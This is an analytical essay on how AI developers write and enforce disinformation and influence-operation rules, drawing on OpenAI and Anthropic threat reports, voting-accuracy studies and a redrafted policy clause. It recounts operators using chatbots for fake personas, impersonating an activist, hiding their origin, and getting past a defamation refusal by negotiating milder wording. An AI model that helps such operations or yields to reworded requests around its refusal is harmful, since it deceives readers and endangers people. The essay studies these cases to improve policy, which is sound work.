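Sanctions on individuals could also affect chatbots. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Commission takes the view that distributing videos or other content by people under an older set of Russia sanctions, even for free, can amount to giving them an economic resource, because it makes them more visible and may help them earn money. The regulation under which the Council sanctioned Jacques Baud defines economic resources in much the same way. If the Commission applied the same reasoning to that regulation, a chatbot that directed users to Baud's videos could breach the asset freeze. Developers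 would then have a legal reason to hide the work of a critic whose opinions remain lawful, and users looking for his side of the dispute might not learn that anything was missing.

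## Rules based on conduct and specific harm

One line of an early Anthropic usage policy, since replaced, banned "coordinated inauthentic behavior or disinformation campaigns". A reviewer enforcing the ban on inauthentic behaviour has to find out whether accounts that look independent belong to one operator, and enforcing the ban on disinformation campaigns also requires her to decide which messages are disinformation. A company or a legislature could keep the rule about behaviour and drop the one about disinformation. It would then need a separate rule for dangerous falsehoods, a way to answer disputed questions and a way to correct its own mistakes.

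### Deception about the source

OpenAI prohibits "deception about the origin of AI-generated content". Such a rule can cover impersonation, forged documents and networks of fake accounts, whether or not the messages are true.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an operation that relied partly on real scholarship. ChatGPT users who were very likely in Russia promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" in Israel. Investigators checked 36 articles credited to its experts and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere. One, about a trade corridor between China and Pakistan, apparently came from Cambridge University Press but carried another professor's name. The deception was in the byline, so a fact-checker who checked only the text might have found no error.

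Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used Claude. In at least seven of them, the operators invented people or news outlets, or hid who was behind a message. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites and more than 250 commenting accounts. It rewrote the same stories with opposite political slants for different audiences, so no list of forbidden narratives would have covered its output. Its sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, which was one sign of coordination.

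In Kenya, someone had Claude write batches of 50 tweets that looked like spontaneous comments. Many of the tweets praised a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Anthropic could ban the user's account without deciding whether the minister deserved the praise.

Falsity mattered more in a case from Bangladesh, where one operator produced at least 1,500 headlines for invented news and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Fact-checkers seldom get such direct evidence of intent, but an AI developer sometimes does, because operators also use its chatbot to plan their work.

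AI companies therefore already police influence operations mostly on the basis of behaviour. OpenAI (2025) says it focuses on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". But companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic calls its cases notable and novel rather than typical. The published cases reveal little about how either company treats an ordinary user whose post a model refuses to write.

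### The activist with a pseudonym

A ban on fake identities can hurt a Russian activist who would risk prison if she wrote under her own name. Anthropic's current section on covert networks covers people who hide who is behind a message, which, read literally, includes her.

An investigator could also mistake her for an influence operator. OpenAI doesn't allow access to its models from Russia, so she needs a VPN, a service that disguises her location. The people promoting the Burke Institute used VPNs too. They wrote their prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to hide linguistic clues to their origin, and she might do the same to keep the police from recognising her style.

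A narrower rule could allow a pseudonym unless it misleads readers about how many people are speaking, their qualifications or who pays them. The activist's readers know she is withholding her name, but readers of "Dr Manuel Godsin" thought they were reading an expert with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that his byline appeared on 53 articles, some written with ChatGPT by a user probably based in Russia, and that investigators found no credible evidence that he exists.

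This exemption shouldn't cover everything a dissident group does. Anthropic linked one of its nine cases to an exiled Iranian opposition movement, the People's Mojahedin. The operators had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then chat in his name with his contacts, who apparently didn't know it wasn't him. They also compiled profiles of people inside Iran, including their arrest histories. Opposing a repressive government doesn't make it acceptable to deceive people whom that government could arrest.

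### Propaganda with a signature

Openly signed propaganda is a bigger problem for these rules. Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, has about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. OpenAI found that some of its users wrote posts for Rybar's own accounts and for accounts with no declared connection to Rybar. A rule against deception about the source covers only the posts on the undeclared accounts, even if the wording is identical.

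Anthropic found that most content from the influence operations drew little or no genuine engagement. The material reached the most people when state media broadcast it by radio, satellite or global television. Rules against hidden identities therefore work best against operations that few people notice, and may do nothing about the state media broadcasts that reach the most people.

A developer can decline to serve a state broadcaster without judging its claims. Anthropic banned an employee of a Russian state outlet who used Claude to write captions, headlines and voiceover scripts for live broadcasts. It classified the case as an influence operation, although captions on a state channel don't hide their source, and viewers who see a logo such as RT's can take the source into account. A published rule against serving state-controlled broadcasters would describe the ban more accurately, and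 investigators can usually establish state control from ownership and funding records.

### Checkable facts and named harms

Some lies are dangerous even when the speaker is open about who they are. OpenAI prohibits "demobilization", which means discouraging people from voting. This rule addresses a specific harm but doesn't require a false statement, so it could cover a Russian opposition leaflet that urges people to boycott a rigged election. A better rule would prohibit knowingly false statements about when, where and how to vote. The wartime equivalent would prohibit lies about evacuation orders, shelters or minefields.

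An election authority's official notice settles the polling date, because the authority sets that date. Such a rule can therefore rely on the notice without making the authorities the judge of truth as in Russia, although it may seem to do so. A ministry's casualty figure describes events that the ministry didn't decide and may want to hide, so Russian courts shouldn't have treated the Defence Ministry's statements about civilian deaths as conclusive.

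The same distinction applies to an evacuation order. The government's record shows which route it told people to take, but not whether the route is safe. A resident who writes that the official route is under fire contradicts the government and may save lives, so the rule must not prohibit her statement.

Researchers can measure how often chatbots get facts about voting wrong because those facts are easy to check. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six chatbots in June 2026 with 20 questions about each of ten US states, in English and Spanish. Fifteen were ordinary voters' questions, and five were leading questions based on disputed or misleading claims. The researchers compiled correct answers to the ordinary questions from official sources before scoring the chatbots' answers to them.

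| Answers to ordinary questions | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Outdated or wrong | 12% | 18% |

Most of the remaining answers left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the date of the November election as the 4th instead of the 3rd. The chatbots did better at rejecting users' false claims. When the researchers asked leading questions in English, no chatbot endorsed the false or misleading claim more than 4 per cent of the time.

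The error rates are probably higher than they would be across the whole country, because de la Fuente and colleagues chose states partly for their new or disputed voting rules. They also asked each question only once. A review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides also found that chatbots got basic information wrong at rates of up to 48 per cent, according to Wilkins (2026) in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*.

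Better data can prevent these errors, but a ban on users' disinformation can't, because people who ask where to vote aren't trying to deceive anyone. By October 2026 OpenAI had connected ChatGPT to information from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles voting rules with state and local officials and tracks changes. ChatGPT's answers also link to official sources. The June test was too early to show whether this helps.

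### Answering contested questions

Developers can't look up who is to blame for a war, but they can have the model explain the dispute. OpenAI says it designs ChatGPT not to "conceal relevant facts or viewpoints" in order to push a user in a particular direction. Under that principle, a chatbot asked whether NATO provoked the invasion should set out the main positions and the evidence for each.

This approach can make a settled question look open, as when chatbots cited Pravda sites among "conflicting reports". In the voting study, Google's Gemini gave ambiguous or hedging responses to 18 per cent of the leading questions in English, and Muse Spark to 22 per cent. A voter who asks about an invented fraud and gets an answer that presents two sides may conclude that some fraud probably occurred.

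The model should therefore give competing views only when the evidence doesn't settle the question. If a user asks whether Russian troops killed civilians in Bucha, it should say yes and explain how investigators know. Someone at the company still has to decide which questions are settled, and may decide wrongly. But a user can check and dispute an answer that cites sources, which she can't do with a refusal.

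Chatbots can already debunk false narratives reasonably well. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), they did so about three-quarters of the time. One expert told NPR that a teacher whose students did as well with an ordinary search engine "would be ecstatic". The comparison is fair because people who get no answer from a chatbot will probably search the web instead.

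In NPR's test, Gemini wrote that one claim "stems from a Russian disinformation campaign aimed at deflecting blame". A claim's origin is useful to know, but it doesn't prove the claim false, so an answer also needs to give the evidence against it.

### Reasons, appeals and outside review

Even good rules need a procedure for correcting mistakes. At a minimum, a company should publish its definition, tell users which rule they broke, let them appeal to someone who didn't make the first decision, and give outsiders enough information to check for patterns. Companies do some of this. OpenAI says it has "clear review processes", and Anthropic publishes some of the websites and account names behind the networks it removes, so that others can examine them. In 2025, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues ranked eight models on free speech, with openness with users about moderation decisions as one criterion.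 Grok 4 came first, but no model received an excellent score.

A case from June 2026 shows why outside review matters. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that the company banned accounts, probably run from China, that blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills. The operators posed as Americans, and their posts linked to legitimate news stories. OpenAI acknowledged that the debate was legitimate and banned the accounts for covert activity.

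But OpenAI depends on data centres, so it had a stake in that debate. The rule is neutral, but a company can still look harder for networks that criticise it than for networks that praise it. To check for this bias, an independent reviewer would need access to cases that OpenAI investigated but didn't publish.

Some critics want more public control over such decisions. WDBO, a Florida radio station, covered Anthropic's findings and quoted a complaint about "value judgments at societal scale without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight." The Council of Europe has called for "more robust oversight and disclosure mechanisms" to detect undue restrictions on speech. An independent body with access to the evidence would meet both demands better than a government ministry, which might have its own reasons for wanting a network removed.

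Explanations can also help people get round the rules. When Claude identified a fabricated dossier on a Malaysian opposition politician as material for political defamation, the operator negotiated milder wording and carried on. A company can reduce this risk by telling users which rule they broke but showing the signals that revealed the violation only to the outside reviewer.

If users can't appeal, hostile states can use the complaints system against their critics. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement described a campaign against Hui Bo, who posts on X. The user said operators provoked Hui into arguments, then filed thousands of reports against his replies, and also created dozens of accounts imitating his. OpenAI couldn't confirm that the reports were sent, but it found that X had restricted Hui's account and that accounts imitating it appeared in search results. A ban on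 impersonation would help Hui against the fake accounts, but he would need an appeal to get the restriction lifted.

Procedure can't make up for a bad rule, however. Igor Orlovsky's case reached Russia's Supreme Court, which gave detailed reasons for upholding his conviction. A company could likewise give reasons and hear appeals while treating every government denial as proof that the government's critics are lying.

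### One clause, rewritten

Suppose a developer's policy says only "Do not generate disinformation". A narrower version might read:

> You may not use the model to pass a message off as coming from a real person or organisation that did not issue it. You may not use it to create invented identities that mislead people about how many people are speaking, what qualifies them or who pays them. You may not use it to tell people something you know to be false about how to vote or how to reach safety. You may use a pseudonym, and you may publish opinions, satire and unconfirmed claims.

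The table compares how the two versions would probably work for six invented requests about the war in Ukraine.

| Request | "Do not generate disinformation" | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| A forged railway notice sending evacuees to a station with no trains | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| 200 accurate comments from invented Germans who support arming Ukraine | Probably misses it, since the comments are accurate | Blocks it |
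| A signed article arguing that NATO provoked the war | May block it, depending on the reviewer | Allows it |
| A Russian activist's pseudonymous post about unconfirmed killings by Russian troops | May block it as unproven | Allows it |
| A story about a massacre that the user admits inventing, for his own blog | Blocks it | Misses it |
| A script for RT, under its own logo, saying Ukraine staged the killings in Bucha | Blocks it | Misses it |

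The narrow rule is better for the two honest writers because they can tell in advance that it allows their texts. It also treats the fake Germans the same whichever side they support. But it allows two serious falsehoods that the broad rule would block.

To cover the invented massacre, the developer could also ban descriptions of events that the user knows never happened but presents as fact. Russia's law on false information about the army similarly requires that the speaker know the information is false, so the developer would have to be strict about proof. It should accept the user's own words as proof, as in this request or the Bangladeshi case, but not a government's denial.

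The addition wouldn't cover the RT script if its author believes the story, or knows it is false but doesn't say so. The developer could still refuse RT as a customer. If it doesn't, the model may help RT broadcast a falsehood about Bucha, though it should give an accurate answer to any viewer who asks what happened there.

The narrow rule is also harder to enforce when an operator asks for the 200 comments in separate conversations, because no single request reveals the plan and the operator may get every comment. To stop this, the developer has to compare conversations and accounts, which means monitoring more of what people write. The Russian activist has more to lose from that monitoring than most users, so the developer should limit how long it keeps the records and who can see them.
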